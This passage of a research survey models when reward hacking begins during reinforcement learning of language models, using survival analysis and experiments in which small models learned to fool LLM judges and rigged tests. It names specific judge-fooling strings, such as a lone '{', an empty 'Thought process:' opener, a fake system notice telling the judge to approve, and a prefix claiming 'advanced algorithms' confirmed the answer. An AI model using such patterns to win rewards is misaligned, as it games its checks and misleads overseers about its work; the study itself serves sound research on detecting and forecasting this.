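This model probably exaggerates the losses, because when an exploit is missing from one batch, the weights keep some of the earlier increase in its probability until other updates reverse it. Still, chance can remove useful variants whenever selection acts on finite samples. According to *drift-diffusion threshold*, a post on LessWrong, natural selection can reliably spread or remove only mutations whose effects are large enough to outweigh chance, and larger populations allow it to act on mutations with smaller effects. Larger batches should similarly make a useful exploit less likely to disappear by chance.

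Honest attempts can also crowd out an exploit. Geodesic simulates a choice between honest attempts, which succeed 80% of the time, and a hack that always works. Most responses fail at first, so the average reward is near 0 and both strategies score far above it. Once honest attempts dominate, the average is about 0.8, and the hack's advantage over the average has shrunk from nearly 1 to 0.2.

If the hack and the faithful solution start out equally likely, following the exact gradient leads to the hack. If the hack starts out much rarer, the model learns the faithful solution first and switches to the hack only after further training. Simulations with sampled responses are less predictable, because some runs sample the hack early and learn it from starting points where the exact gradient would have led to the faithful solution over the same number of steps.

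In this toy model, crowding out only delays the hack, because training on the exact gradient always converges to the action with the highest reward. The hazard would be high at first, fall as honest solutions spread, and rise again once the hack's remaining advantage of 0.2 had had enough time to shift the policy. Runs that stopped while the hazard was low would look permanently safe.

### Exploration that shrinks

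Training can also make a model less likely to try an exploit. Probabilities add up to 1, so reinforcing honest solutions leaves less probability for other responses. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) studies how models come to use fewer strategies during reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. In the equations it derives, responses with an above-average advantage gain probability, and the model tends to stop producing less favoured ones.

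Suppose that the exploit's probability decays exponentially until the model first samples it:

p(t) = p₀ × e^(−ct).

The hazard falls at the same rate, and adding it up over training gives

H(t) = (Np₀/c) × (1 − e^(−ct)).

This total never exceeds Np₀/c, however long training lasts, so a share e^(−Np₀/c) of runs never hacks. With N = 256, p₀ = 0.00001 and c = 0.005, the probability halves every 139 steps, the total never exceeds 0.512, and 60% of runs never hack. By step 400, 36% of runs have begun to hack, and another 4% will begin later. Under blind search, 64% have begun by step 400.

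All these runs start with the same chance of finding the exploit. The 60% that never hack differ from the rest only in what they happened to sample before that chance decayed. The share of runs that never hack depends strongly on the decay rate, rising from 8% at c = 0.001 to 88% at c = 0.02.

It also depends on the form of the decay. If the probability instead falls as p₀/(1 + ct), the cumulative hazard is (Np₀/c) × ln(1 + ct), which has no upper limit, so every run eventually hacks.

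| Still clean at step | Exponential decay | Slower decay, p₀/(1 + ct) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 64% | 57% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 13% |

The two rules make opposite predictions about whether any run is safe in the long term, but a 400-step experiment would need hundreds of runs to distinguish 64% from 57% by counting clean runs. A falling hazard also doesn't prove that exploration is shrinking, because the hazard also falls when runs with different constant hazards are pooled.

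The probability p that a model writes a working exploit may also rise as the model becomes more capable. If p rises by 0.5% per step, the hazard rises exponentially, and the median onset comes at about step 171, compared with 271 if p stays constant. Measuring p at several checkpoints of runs that have not yet started reward hacking would show whether it is rising or falling.

### A change in the schedule

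In the previous accounts, the hazard changes only through what the model samples and learns. Researchers also change the training conditions, such as by introducing harder problems, raising the sampling temperature, replacing the judge, or relaxing a penalty for departing from the original model. If such a change makes the exploit more likely, the hazard jumps at the same step in every run.

For example, suppose blind search applies, but a batch of unusual problems raises p from 0.00001 to 0.001 for steps 201 to 205. About 60% of runs are still clean at step 200. The expected number of exploits over the next five steps is 5 × 256 × 0.001 = 1.28, so 72% of those clean runs, or 43% of all runs, find the exploit in that time. If the change were permanent, the hazard would rise to a higher level and stay there, and a bump would appear only because so few clean runs remained.

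Sparse evaluation can also create such a cluster, and so can a steady process that takes about 200 steps in every run. Moving the schedule change to step 300 in a new set of runs would distinguish its effect from these, since a cluster caused by the schedule should move with it.

The order of the training problems can affect when reward hacking begins. SimHack has 992 problems and uses 16 per step, so one pass through the data takes 62 steps. Suppose only one problem can be exploited, and each response to that problem has a 1% chance of using the exploit. With 16 responses per problem, the hazard is about 15% at the step that contains this problem and zero at the others. If every run uses the same data order, onsets occur only at the steps that contain this problem. If the seed shuffles the data, the problem comes up at different steps in different runs, and the hazard averaged across runs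 looks nearly flat.

### Drift and noise

All the routes so far involve finding an exploit. Hacking might instead begin because training steadily pushes every run in the same direction until its behaviour changes. A simple model is a random walk towards a threshold, where each training step moves the run forward by v on average, with standard deviation σ.

If the threshold is at distance R, a typical run arrives after t = R/v steps. By then the random variation has built up to σ√t, and covering that distance takes σ√t/v steps. Dividing by t gives the relative spread:

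σ/(v√t).

Onsets near step 100 vary by about 10% when the noise in one step equals the drift, and by about 50% when the noise is five times the drift. With little noise, the hazard stays close to zero for most of the wait and then climbs steeply near step R/v. With strong noise, some runs start hacking much earlier, and the hazard rises sooner and less steeply.

Two recent experiments illustrate the two extremes. Neither involves reward hacking, so they serve only as analogues.

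Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, studied runs in which reward suddenly collapses. In asynchronous training, the model learns from responses written by an older copy of itself, which is refreshed periodically. The researchers trained Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems, varying the learning rate and the number of updates between refreshes.

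Among the runs that collapsed, the time of collapse depended only on the learning rate. Runs with learning rates of 10⁻⁶, 5 × 10⁻⁷, 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁷ collapsed at 32, 64, 160 and 320 updates, so the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates was always 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. For the larger model with 32 updates between refreshes, the researchers repeated each setting with three seeds, which changed the data order and the sampled responses. At every learning rate, all three runs collapsed in the same batch of responses.

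The collapse times are only accurate to within 32 updates. The agreement between runs means little at the highest learning rate, where collapse came in the first batch after a refresh, but it is much more informative at the lowest rate. If the collapses were memoryless with an average wait of 320 updates, three runs would fall in the same 32-update interval only about 0.3% of the time.

Song and colleagues explain the agreement with a drift model, though they have not yet measured the drift directly. Outdated responses push the model further in the direction it has already moved, and the optimiser limits the size of each step, so the model drifts at a nearly constant speed until training breaks down. The random differences between seeds mostly cancel out. At slightly lower learning rates, all three seeds remained stable for 500 updates, so whether a run collapsed also depended on the settings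 rather than the seed. Shrinking exploration should produce a different pattern, in which some runs of a single recipe stay clean and others do not.

Waiting times varied far more in *Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026), which trained small transformers with ordinary supervised learning. Each input string had several possible answers, and an extra token showed which one was correct. The models first learned to guess among the answers while ignoring the token. Their loss plateaued for hundreds or thousands of steps, then dropped sharply when they began to use the token.

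With three seeds in each of nine settings, the standard deviation of the waiting time ranged from 22% to 71% of the mean, with a median of 31%. In one setting, the mean was 10,867 steps and the standard deviation was 3,349. Sahasrabudhe attributes the variation to the shape of the loss surface. During the plateau, the model sat near a saddle point, where the downward curvature was at least 500 times smaller than the steepest curvature. Successive movements of the weights pointed in almost unrelated directions, as in a random walk, and lined up only when the loss began to fall.

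These waits are noisy but not memoryless. Three memoryless waits would have a relative spread of 31% or less only about a tenth of the time, but the waits in five of the nine settings did. Internal measurements fit this, since the models began to use the extra token about halfway through the wait, long before the loss dropped. A comparable experiment on reward hacking would look for changes inside the model before a run produces its first exploit.

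The learning rate had opposite effects in the two experiments. Doubling it halved the time to collapse in Song and colleagues' runs, but raising it from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻³ in Sahasrabudhe's main comparison lengthened the wait from 2,100 to 7,550 steps. Varying the learning rate could therefore help distinguish steady drift from a noisy search when there are too few runs to show the shape of the hazard.

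### Predicted shapes and spreads

| Mechanism | Hazard of a clean run | Relative spread of onset steps |
|---|---|---|
| Blind search | Constant | About 1 |
| k rewarded exploits needed, at a constant rate | Starts near zero, rises to a plateau | 1/√k |
| One discovery, then growth over a fixed number of steps | Zero during the delay, then constant | Slightly below 1 (0.93 for a 28-step delay) |
| Each rewarded exploit multiplies p by m | Starts near zero, then rises | √((m − 1)/(m + 1)) |
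| Exploration shrinks exponentially | Falls towards zero, and some runs never hack | Undefined for all runs; about 1 among those that hack |
| Temporary schedule change | Bump at the same step in every run | Very small among onsets in the bump |
| Drift towards a threshold | Near zero, then a rise that is steeper when noise is weak | σ/(v√t) |

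## Competing exploits in a study of flawed LLM judges

The predicted hazard shapes all describe a single exploit, but a flawed reward often has several flaws, and a run can begin to hack through any of them. To study this, Lyu and colleagues gave a small model 14 ways to fool a judge, predicted which one each run would exploit first, and then trained the model to test their predictions. The steps at which hacking began also allow a rough check on whether the hazard rises, falls or stays constant.

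### Fourteen patterns and seven judges

The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, answered mathematics problems whose solutions were whole numbers. A judge compared each answer with the correct one, and its verdict was the only reward.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the source of 13 of the 14 answer patterns, including a lone "{", random characters, the word "True" and a fake system notice with an instruction for the judge to approve. The fourteenth, from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, is an opening phrase such as "Thought process:" with nothing after it.

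Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a small model to check answers made it more accurate, but a model trained against this improved judge learned to hack it. The original, less accurate judge was not exploited. Lyu and colleagues suspected that a judge's flaws only partly explain this result, because a model can't exploit a pattern it never produces.

Their model produced these patterns on its own in only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses, so the researchers planted them before reinforcement learning began. They fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with exploit strings. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and these shares rotated across three seeds so that every pattern had each share once. A pattern that the judge readily accepted was therefore common in one starting model and rare in another.

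The 36 main runs fall into three groups.

| Group | Judges | Problems | Seeds | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 4 | hard and easy | 3 | 24 |
| Held-out judges | 3 | hard | 3 | 9 |
| Control, nothing planted | 1 | hard | 3 | 3 |

Problems counted as hard if the original model solved them once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if it solved them five to seven times. Each run lasted 300 steps, and at each step the model generated eight responses to each of 32 problems. The researchers evaluated the model every 10 steps and applied their two-evaluation onset rule to each pattern separately. The pattern with the earliest onset counted as the run's winner.

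### Calculating exposure

The exposure of a pattern, its expected number of rewarded responses per step, is the product of three numbers:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses that use the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts.

The researchers measured how often the model used each pattern by sampling 16 responses to each of 250 problems. They measured how often the judge accepted each exploit string by submitting it as the answer to 471 other problems.

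In one run, for example, 2.13% of the model's responses claimed that "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the answer, a pattern the researchers call an adversarial prefix. The judge accepted this string on 61% of problems. With 256 responses per step, the exposure is

256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.33.

The same judge also accepted the "answer explanation", in which the model promises a proof but never gives one, on 90% of problems. But only 0.59% of the model's responses used this pattern, so its exposure was about 1.35. The answer explanation ranks first by acceptance rate, but the adversarial prefix ranks first by exposure and became the dominant exploit in the run.

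### Which pattern came first

Hacking began in 12 of the 21 hard-problem runs with planted patterns, and in none of the 12 easy-problem runs or the three control runs. In every run where hacking began, the winning pattern was the one with the highest exposure. It was also the most readily accepted pattern in six of these runs and the most frequently produced in two. In five runs, it was neither.

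Acceptance alone still predicted well whether a pattern would be exploited. If we pick one exploited and one unexploited pattern at random from the core runs, the exploited one has the higher acceptance rate 93.7% of the time and the higher exposure 97.4% of the time. The advantage of exposure is clearer when predicting which of several patterns that the judge wrongly accepts will spread first.

Exposure also helped predict whether a run would hack. Among patterns with an onset in the core runs, the lowest exposure was 1.92. This cutoff correctly predicted whether hacking occurred in eight of the nine hard-problem runs with held-out judges. The exception had a top exposure of 2.74 but still showed no hacking at step 300.

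The cutoff fails completely on easy problems, where patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread. Exposure counts rewards without weighting them by advantage, which is much smaller on easy problems. The two sets of problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain all of the difference.

The experiment helps explain Huang and colleagues' puzzle. Their fine-tuned judge accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, while the model it came from accepted it on 13%. With the same starting models and hard problems, hacking began in all three runs against the fine-tuned judge and in one of three against the original. The fine-tuned judge was again more accurate on ordinary answers.

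### Predictions recorded before training

A score that fits completed runs may fail on new ones. Lyu and colleagues therefore recorded predictions for ten further runs before training them. They predicted the winner from exposure and its onset step from a formula fitted to the 12 winners in the main runs:

ln(onset step) = 5.64 − 1.03 × ln(exposure).

An exposure of 1 gives an onset near step 281, and doubling the exposure roughly halves the wait.

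Four of the new runs repeated earlier ones with one pattern masked by a rule that always rejected it. This imitates a developer who patches one flaw and leaves the rest. Exposure correctly predicted the winner in three of the four runs. Onset in those three came at steps 60, 80 and 50, compared with predictions of 55, 61 and 66. Acceptance alone predicted the wrong winner every time. In the two runs where the researchers masked the original winner, the first onset came only 10 and 20 steps later than before, because another pattern took its place.

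Exposure failed to predict the winning exploit here. The fake system notice ranked first by exposure, but the adversarial prefix, which ranked third, won. The judge accepted 30% of responses that used the notice, but it also accepted 26% of all responses from the starting model. A response with the notice was therefore hardly more likely than an average one to earn a reward, so training reinforced it only weakly.

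Lyu and colleagues also test a score that accounts for this. If the judge accepts a share q of all responses, the average advantage of a pattern that it accepts with probability a is roughly

(a − q) / √(q(1 − q)).

This is 0.09 for the system notice and 0.80 for the adversarial prefix. In the core runs, multiplying by how often the model uses each pattern gives a better score than exposure, mainly because it ranks the patterns on easy problems lower. But it also failed to identify the winner of the fourth masked run, ranking the answer explanation first and the adversarial prefix second.

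The other six runs addressed an objection to the main experiment, in which exploit strings had replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. In these runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, in a combined 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted a different winner from acceptance alone or frequency alone.

| Judge and seed | Winner (exposure) | Other planted pattern (exposure) | Predicted onset (90% range) | Observed onset |
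|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, seed 0 | adversarial prefix (3.33) | answer explanation (1.35) | 82 (44–153) | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, seed 1 | adversarial prefix (3.37) | answer explanation (0.89) | 81 (43–151) | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, seed 0 | "{" (4.33) | "Thought process:" (1.46) | 62 (33–117) | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, seed 1 | "{" (4.55) | "Thought process:" (1.24) | 59 (32–111) | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, seed 0 | answer explanation (3.23) | system notice (1.43) | 84 (45–158) | 60 |
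| Qwen2.5-Math, seed 1 | answer explanation (3.66) | system notice (1.55) | 74 (40–139) | 50 |

Exposure correctly predicted all six winners, and every onset fell inside its predicted range. But all six came early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step. If early and late errors were equally likely, six errors in the same direction would occur about 3% of the time. The winners needed about as many rewarded responses as the winners in the main runs but collected them faster. Their rate per step was 2.1 to 3.4 times their initial exposure, compared with 1.2 to 2.6 times in the main runs. A forecast based on the starting model can't include this later growth, which seems to differ when fewer patterns compete.

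The first exploit to reach onset didn't always last. In three of the first four runs in the table, the other planted pattern reached onset 10, 20 or 130 steps later and had replaced the first by step 300. In each case, the judge accepted the later pattern more readily. Once the first exploit makes up most of a group, the group's average reward approaches that exploit's acceptance rate, so only a pattern with a higher rate still earns a positive advantage. Exposure at the start of training therefore predicts which exploit begins first, but not necessarily which one dominates at the end.

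### A separate hazard for each exploit

To compare exploits, we can divide the overall hazard into cause-specific hazards. For exploit k,

hₖ(t) = P(T = t and exploit k comes first, given T ≥ t).

If no two exploits begin at the same evaluation within a run, the cause-specific hazards sum to the overall hazard. At each step, the hazard for exploit k is estimated as dₖ/r, where dₖ is the number of runs in which exploit k is the first to begin and r is the number of runs still at risk.

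Suppose that "{" came first in runs A, B and C of the ten invented runs, and "Thought process:" came first in runs D and F. When run D begins to hack at step 130, seven runs are still at risk, because A, B and C began to hack earlier. The estimated hazard at that step is 1/7 for "Thought process:" and zero for "{". In the data for "Thought process:", an analyst records A, B and C as censored at steps 60, 90 and 90, when they began to hack.

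Censoring a run once "{" has won it is valid here, although censoring runs that an engineer stopped for suspicious behaviour is a mistake. Beyersmann, Schmoor and Schumacher (2025) explain in *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* that a cause-specific hazard applies only to subjects that have not yet had any of the competing events. A run that "{" has won is outside this group by definition, so we need no assumption about what it would have done next. Crashes and other ordinary losses must still meet the independent censoring condition.

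The analysis can't show what would happen if a developer removed one of the exploits. That would require knowing how the onset times of different exploits are related, and each run records only which exploit came first and when. The notes titled *Heckman and Honoré (1989)* describe a theorem by Cox and Tsiatis. For any set of related onset times, there is a set of independent ones that would produce exactly the same data on first events, so more runs of the same kind can't show whether the onset times are related.

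Independence is also implausible in this experiment, because the exploits compete for a share of the same responses and each reward for one changes the baseline for the others. The masked runs do not need to assume independence, because they remove an exploit and retrain the model.

### Each exploit's share of first onsets

A developer may also ask what share of runs will begin to hack through a particular exploit by step 400. This probability is called the cumulative incidence. A common mistake is to draw a Kaplan–Meier curve for the exploit, with all the others treated as censoring, and subtract it from one. For "Thought process:" in the ten runs, this gives

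1 − (6/7 × 4/5) = 0.31.

The estimate is too high because the Kaplan–Meier method treats a censored run as if it could still have the event later. In run A, "Thought process:" can no longer come first because "{" already came first.

Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004), in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*, describe the correct calculation in two steps:

1. Estimate the chance of having had no event of any kind just before each onset, using the ordinary Kaplan–Meier curve.
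2. Multiply this chance by the cause-specific hazard at that onset, and add up the results.

The curve for the ten runs is at 0.70 just before step 130 and 0.60 just before step 210, so the cumulative incidence of "Thought process:" is

0.70 × 1/7 + 0.60 × 1/5 = 0.22.

| By step 400 | "{" | "Thought process:" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative incidence | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| One minus Kaplan–Meier | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.61 |

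The cumulative incidences add up to 0.52, which equals one minus the overall survival estimate of 0.48. The Kaplan–Meier versions add up to 0.61, which is more than the estimated share of runs that hack at all.

All of the Kaplan–Meier method's error falls on the "Thought process:" exploit, because its onsets came later. Espuny-Pujol (2026), in *Measuring Kaplan–Meier Overestimation Under Competing Risks*, shows that the error depends on the order of events as well as their number. In one example, 30 of 100 patients relapse and 40 die without relapsing. If all the deaths come first, 30 of the 60 remaining patients relapse, and the method estimates the risk of relapse as 0.50 instead of 0.30. If all the relapses come first, it gives the correct 0.30. In a study of reward hacking, the method would therefore overestimate the risk of slower exploits most.

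An exploit's cumulative incidence, even when calculated correctly, depends on the hazards of competing exploits as well as its own. Suppose one exploit has a constant hazard of 0.002 per step and another has 0.004. By step 300, the slower one has come first in about 28% of runs. If the faster exploit's hazard triples to 0.012, the slower one's cumulative incidence drops to 14%, although its own hazard hasn't changed. A drop in cumulative incidence is therefore not evidence that the judge has become better at rejecting that exploit.

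### The Cox model and the hazard ratio

Lyu and colleagues used a Cox model to estimate how exposure affects these hazards. The model assumes that

h(t) = h₀(t) × exposure^β,

where h₀(t) is a baseline hazard that may take any shape over training. The exponent β determines how much more likely a high-exposure pattern is to have its onset at any given step.

The estimate of β comes from comparing, at each onset, the exposure of the winning pattern with the exposures of the others at risk at that step. The baseline hazard is the same for all of them, so it cancels out. This makes the method useful when there are few onsets, but the estimated β alone doesn't show whether the hazard rises or falls over training.

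In the 33 main runs with planted patterns, the hazard ratio was 10.5 for each 2.72-fold increase in exposure (one unit of natural log), with a 95% interval of 5.1 to 58.8. β is therefore ln(10.5), or 2.35, and doubling the exposure multiplies the hazard by about 5, with an interval of 3 to 17.

In the run with exposures of 3.33 and 1.35, the adversarial prefix would have about 8.4 times the hazard of the answer explanation. If one of these two exploits appears first, the chance that it is the adversarial prefix is 8.4/9.4, or 89%. Using the limits of the interval instead gives chances of 81% and 98%.

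The interval is wide because the estimate rests on only 12 first onsets. The highest-exposure pattern also began first every time, so when the researchers compared patterns only within each run, a larger exposure effect β always fit the data better. The finite value of 10.5 must therefore depend on comparisons between runs, which also differed in their judges and problems.

Blind search predicts a much smaller effect. If one rewarded exploit were enough to start hacking, doubling the exposure would double the hazard, and the hazard ratio per log unit would be 2.72, well below the interval's lower limit of 5.1.

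### What the numbers imply about the shape

Lyu and colleagues did not estimate how the hazard changes over training, but their published numbers allow two rough calculations that are not in their paper. Both assume that onset times follow a Weibull distribution, whose hazard rises when the shape parameter k is above 1.

The first compares the effect of exposure on the hazard with its effect on the onset step. According to the timing formula, doubling the exposure roughly halves the wait until onset. If the hazard were constant, halving the wait would require doubling the hazard, but the Cox model implies a fivefold increase. The two results are consistent if the baseline hazard rises during training. A pattern with twice the exposure would then start earlier, when the baseline hazard is still low, so halving the wait would require a much higher hazard ratio.

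*Impact of a non-constant baseline hazard on detection of time-dependent treatment effects* gives the exact relation for a Weibull model. The effect on the log hazard equals minus the effect on log time, multiplied by the shape. Hence

k = 2.35 / 1.03 ≈ 2.3.

The interval for the hazard ratio gives shapes from 1.6 to 4.0, without allowing for uncertainty in the slope of −1.03.

The second calculation uses the scatter of onsets around the timing formula. Siegfried, Tamási and Hothorn (2026), in *Smooth transformation models for survival analysis*, write the Weibull model as a formula for log time plus a random error, whose size is inversely proportional to the shape. The standard deviation of log time is 1.28/k. Lyu and colleagues report a residual standard deviation of 0.38, so

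k = 1.28 / 0.38 ≈ 3.4.

Doubling the step number multiplies the hazard by about 2.5 with a shape of 2.3 and by about 5.3 with a shape of 3.4. Both calculations point to a rising hazard, though the steepness differs.

The many-hits model predicts such a rise but can't explain the size of the scatter. If an onset required a fixed number of rewards, between 234 and 804, chance alone would make onsets vary by only 4% to 7%. The scatter in the main runs is at least five times larger. These runs used different judges and patterns, so much of the scatter probably comes from differences in how many rewards an onset took and how quickly the pattern grew.

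The six runs with two planted patterns support this explanation. All six onsets came earlier than predicted, by about a third on average. After correcting for this shared error, they vary by only about 6% around the predictions. Evaluating every 10 steps could alone produce that much variation when onsets fall near step 50. The hazard within a single recipe may therefore rise much more steeply than a shape of 2.3 or 3.4 suggests, although six runs with similar exposures are weak evidence.

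### Does the rising hazard survive the omissions?

The timing formula uses only runs that hacked, which is the same mistake as averaging onset steps without the censored runs. Leaving out late onsets makes the scatter look smaller and the shape parameter look larger. It can also make the slope too shallow, because low-exposure runs enter the data only if they hack early.

Still, the omission is unlikely to make a constant hazard appear to rise this steeply. With a constant hazard and no cutoff, the standard deviation of log onset would be 1.28. If the hazard were so low that the observed onsets were spread evenly over the 300 steps, it would still be close to 1, far above 0.38. The slope also counts against a constant hazard, which would require a slope of −2.35 instead of −1.03, so that doubling the exposure cut the wait to a fifth.

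The clean run with an exposure of 2.74 is harder to reconcile with the fitted shapes. The formula predicts that hacking would begin near step 100, yet it had not begun by step 300. A delay this long would occur in about one in 1,000 runs with a shape of 2.3, and almost never with a shape of 3.4. Something other than exposure probably protected this run, so a single Weibull curve can't describe all the judges.

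The 12 onsets are also not fully independent evidence, because their runs started from only three checkpoints, one per seed. When the six later runs are included and the results are counted by checkpoint, exposure correctly predicted every winner at all nine checkpoints, while acceptance alone did so at two and frequency alone at four. The advantage over acceptance remains statistically significant (p = 0.016), but the advantage over frequency narrowly misses significance (p = 0.063). A similar correction for the Weibull shapes would require the onset step and exposure of each run.

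The most important limitation is that the researchers planted the exploits. At an exposure of 3.33, the first training step has a 96% chance of containing at least one rewarded exploit. Even at 1.92, the lowest exposure at which hacking began in the main runs, the chance is 85%. These runs therefore had almost no search phase, and the rising hazard describes how an exploit spreads once the model is producing it.

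Even if the judge accepted all 14 patterns, their combined exposure in the original model would be below 0.03, so the first rewarded exploit would take more than 30 steps on average to appear. The timing formula comes from 300-step runs in which rewards arrived from the start, so the onset it predicts, beyond step 10,000, is not a reliable estimate of how long a model would take to find and spread an exploit that nobody had planted.

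## How rarity, task difficulty and training recipe move the onset

Lyu and colleagues planted exploits common enough to earn rewards from the first training step. Rarer exploits should take longer to spread, but it isn't obvious how much longer. Other experiments from 2026 vary how often the model initially shows the rewarded behaviour, the difficulty of the real task, the type of flaw in the reward, and the training settings.

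### Common and rare words

In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect, which offers hosted training, asked a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded every story that contained a particular word. Each word had its own run of 100 steps, with 128 responses per step.

| Rewarded word | Share of responses at the start | Steps until half of responses contain it | Implied growth rate |
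|---|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.22 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 0.23 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.12 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.13 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | not reached by step 100 | below 0.065 |

A sixth word, "whisper", was already in 84% of stories at the start, so it has no onset. The run for "Tuesday" is right-censored at step 100, when 47.7% of stories contained the word. That run was probably only a few steps from the 50% threshold, and a 5% threshold would have recorded an onset.

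The last column assumes logistic growth. If a word starts in a share x₀ of responses and reaches half of them after t steps, the growth rate is

g = ln((1 − x₀)/x₀) / t.

For "midnight", the rate is ln(63)/18, or about 0.23 per step. The two most common words have almost the same rate. At that rate, doubling the starting share moves the onset about three steps earlier, which agrees with Prime Intellect's estimate of three to five steps for words above 1%.

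A single growth rate doesn't fit the rarer words. At 0.225 per step, "ocean" would have appeared in half of responses by step 24, "copper" by step 26 and "Tuesday" by step 29. "Ocean" and "copper" took about 20 steps longer, and "Tuesday" took at least 71 steps longer. Prime Intellect attributes the slow start to a search phase that takes up most of the time when a word is rare.

However, the wait for the first example is too short to explain the delay. At the measured rates, a story with "copper" should first appear after about three steps on average, and one with "Tuesday" after about six. The words must therefore have spread slowly even after the model first earned a reward for them. Chance may have removed the early gains, or a word may spread more slowly while it is rare, as in Geodesic's toy model.

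The starting rates could also be wrong. The percentages for "ocean", "copper" and "Tuesday" match three, two and one occurrences in 640 responses. A single occurrence is compatible with a true rate from 0.004% to 0.87%. At the lower limit, the first "Tuesday" would take about 200 steps to appear, so a long search would be unsurprising.

A run that rewarded the word "silver" gives some evidence of a slow start followed by ordinary growth. The share of responses containing the word stayed near zero for a while, then rose to about half in roughly 20 steps. A growth rate of 0.23 would take it from 1% to 50% in the same time. Prime Intellect also found that the variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of when the share reached half. This peak can't serve as an early warning, because the variance of a yes-or-no reward is always largest when half the responses earn it.

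Besides rarity, the words differed in how much rewarding them changed the rest of the stories. Rewarding "copper" changed little else, since copper keys and copper-coloured leaves fit easily into a forest. Rewarding "Tuesday" changed the frequency of nine other tracked words by more than five percentage points, and "iron" alone rose by 20 points. The model seems to have switched to a different kind of story, which may have slowed it down. With one reported run per word, this effect can't be separated from rarity or chance.

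Prime Intellect concludes that rare exploits take longer to spread, but that no exploit is too rare to spread. The experiment supports this only down to about 1 in 640 responses, and an exploit that appears once in 100,000 responses is more than 150 times rarer than that.

### Estimating rates too low to observe

Extending the comparison to much rarer exploits requires measuring their starting rates. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) note in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that reliably estimating a probability near 1 in 100,000 may take about a million samples. Even a million samples would contain only about ten examples, so the relative error would be roughly 30%.

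Liu and colleagues' method uses the same number of samples more efficiently. It pauses partly written responses at several points and groups them by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event. It then copies responses from sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The final estimate is the total weight of the responses that show the event. This estimate is correct on average for any choice of groups, but good groups make it much less noisy. Liu and colleagues tested the method on safety problems such as toxic stories, which differ from exploits in reinforcement learning.

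*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) describes another approach, importance sampling. Researchers sample from an altered distribution in which the event is more common, then weight each example by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the altered one.

EleutherAI, an AI research organisation, tried this on exploits in programming problems. It fine-tuned an open reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20b, on one set of exploit types and measured how often the model used other types at successive checkpoints. To make these exploits more common, the researchers trained a second copy of the model on exploit solutions without reasoning. They gave the first model the opening words of this copy's reasoning about each problem, then corrected for how unlikely the first model was to write those words itself.

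| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Rate from direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 |

The first estimate is about 100,000 times too low, and the last is above 1, which is impossible for a probability. The early error would make a forecast of onset far too late. With 256 responses per step, blind search would take about 14 steps to find the first exploit at the directly measured rate, but 1.3 million steps at the estimated rate. The direct measurement at checkpoint 1 is also rough, because it is based on two exploits in about 10,000 attempts.

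EleutherAI traced the error to how early exploits arose. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of successful exploits followed reasoning that contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass", compared with 17% at checkpoint 44. The model produced most of its early exploits by accident. The borrowed openings steered it towards deliberate exploits, so the method missed the way most early exploits arose.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. The trend over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated six cases in which the exploit rate later passed 10% from ten in which it didn't. But eight of those ten came from control models that had never trained on exploits, so the test was easy. The models were also trained with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies examples, instead of reinforcement learning.

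*Investigating reward hacking* reports that EleutherAI first tried reinforcement learning with Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to hack very slowly, or not at all within any run the group could afford, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In the example shown, the gap between the flawed reward and a secure one grew five times more slowly than the flawed reward, and honest but buggy answers caused much of that gap. Runs like these belong in the data as right-censored records.

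### Simulating a run before training it

Deng and colleagues measure starting rates by ordinary sampling, then simulate how training changes them, using a table of probabilities in place of the language model. Their data set covers 33 training recipes and two flaws: the rigged test function and a check that uses only the examples visible in the prompt.

1. Sample the starting model on every training problem and record what share of its responses are correct, hacking or neither.
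2. At each simulated step, take the problems that the recipe schedules and draw the planned number of responses at random from these shares.
3. Compare each response's reward with the others for the same problem, as GRPO does.
4. Use the results to update the shares for every problem, including those outside the batch.
5. Continue to the last step, then start again with new random draws.

The update works on log-odds. Let Δ be the change since the start in the log-odds of hacking, relative to responses that are neither correct nor hacking. Apart from a smoothing term, each step adds

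η × (A × Δ + b),

where η follows the recipe's learning rate. The term A strengthens or weakens changes that have already occurred, and b adds new ones. Both depend on which responses the simulator has just drawn, so hacking on one problem can make hacking more likely on another. If A were zero and b constant, the odds would rise by the same factor at each step, as in logistic growth.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They then predicted the onset for eight recipes that trained a 4-billion-parameter model, using 100 simulated runs for each. The table compares these predictions with ones made from five real runs of the target recipe. Both sets of predictions were tested against the other five real runs.

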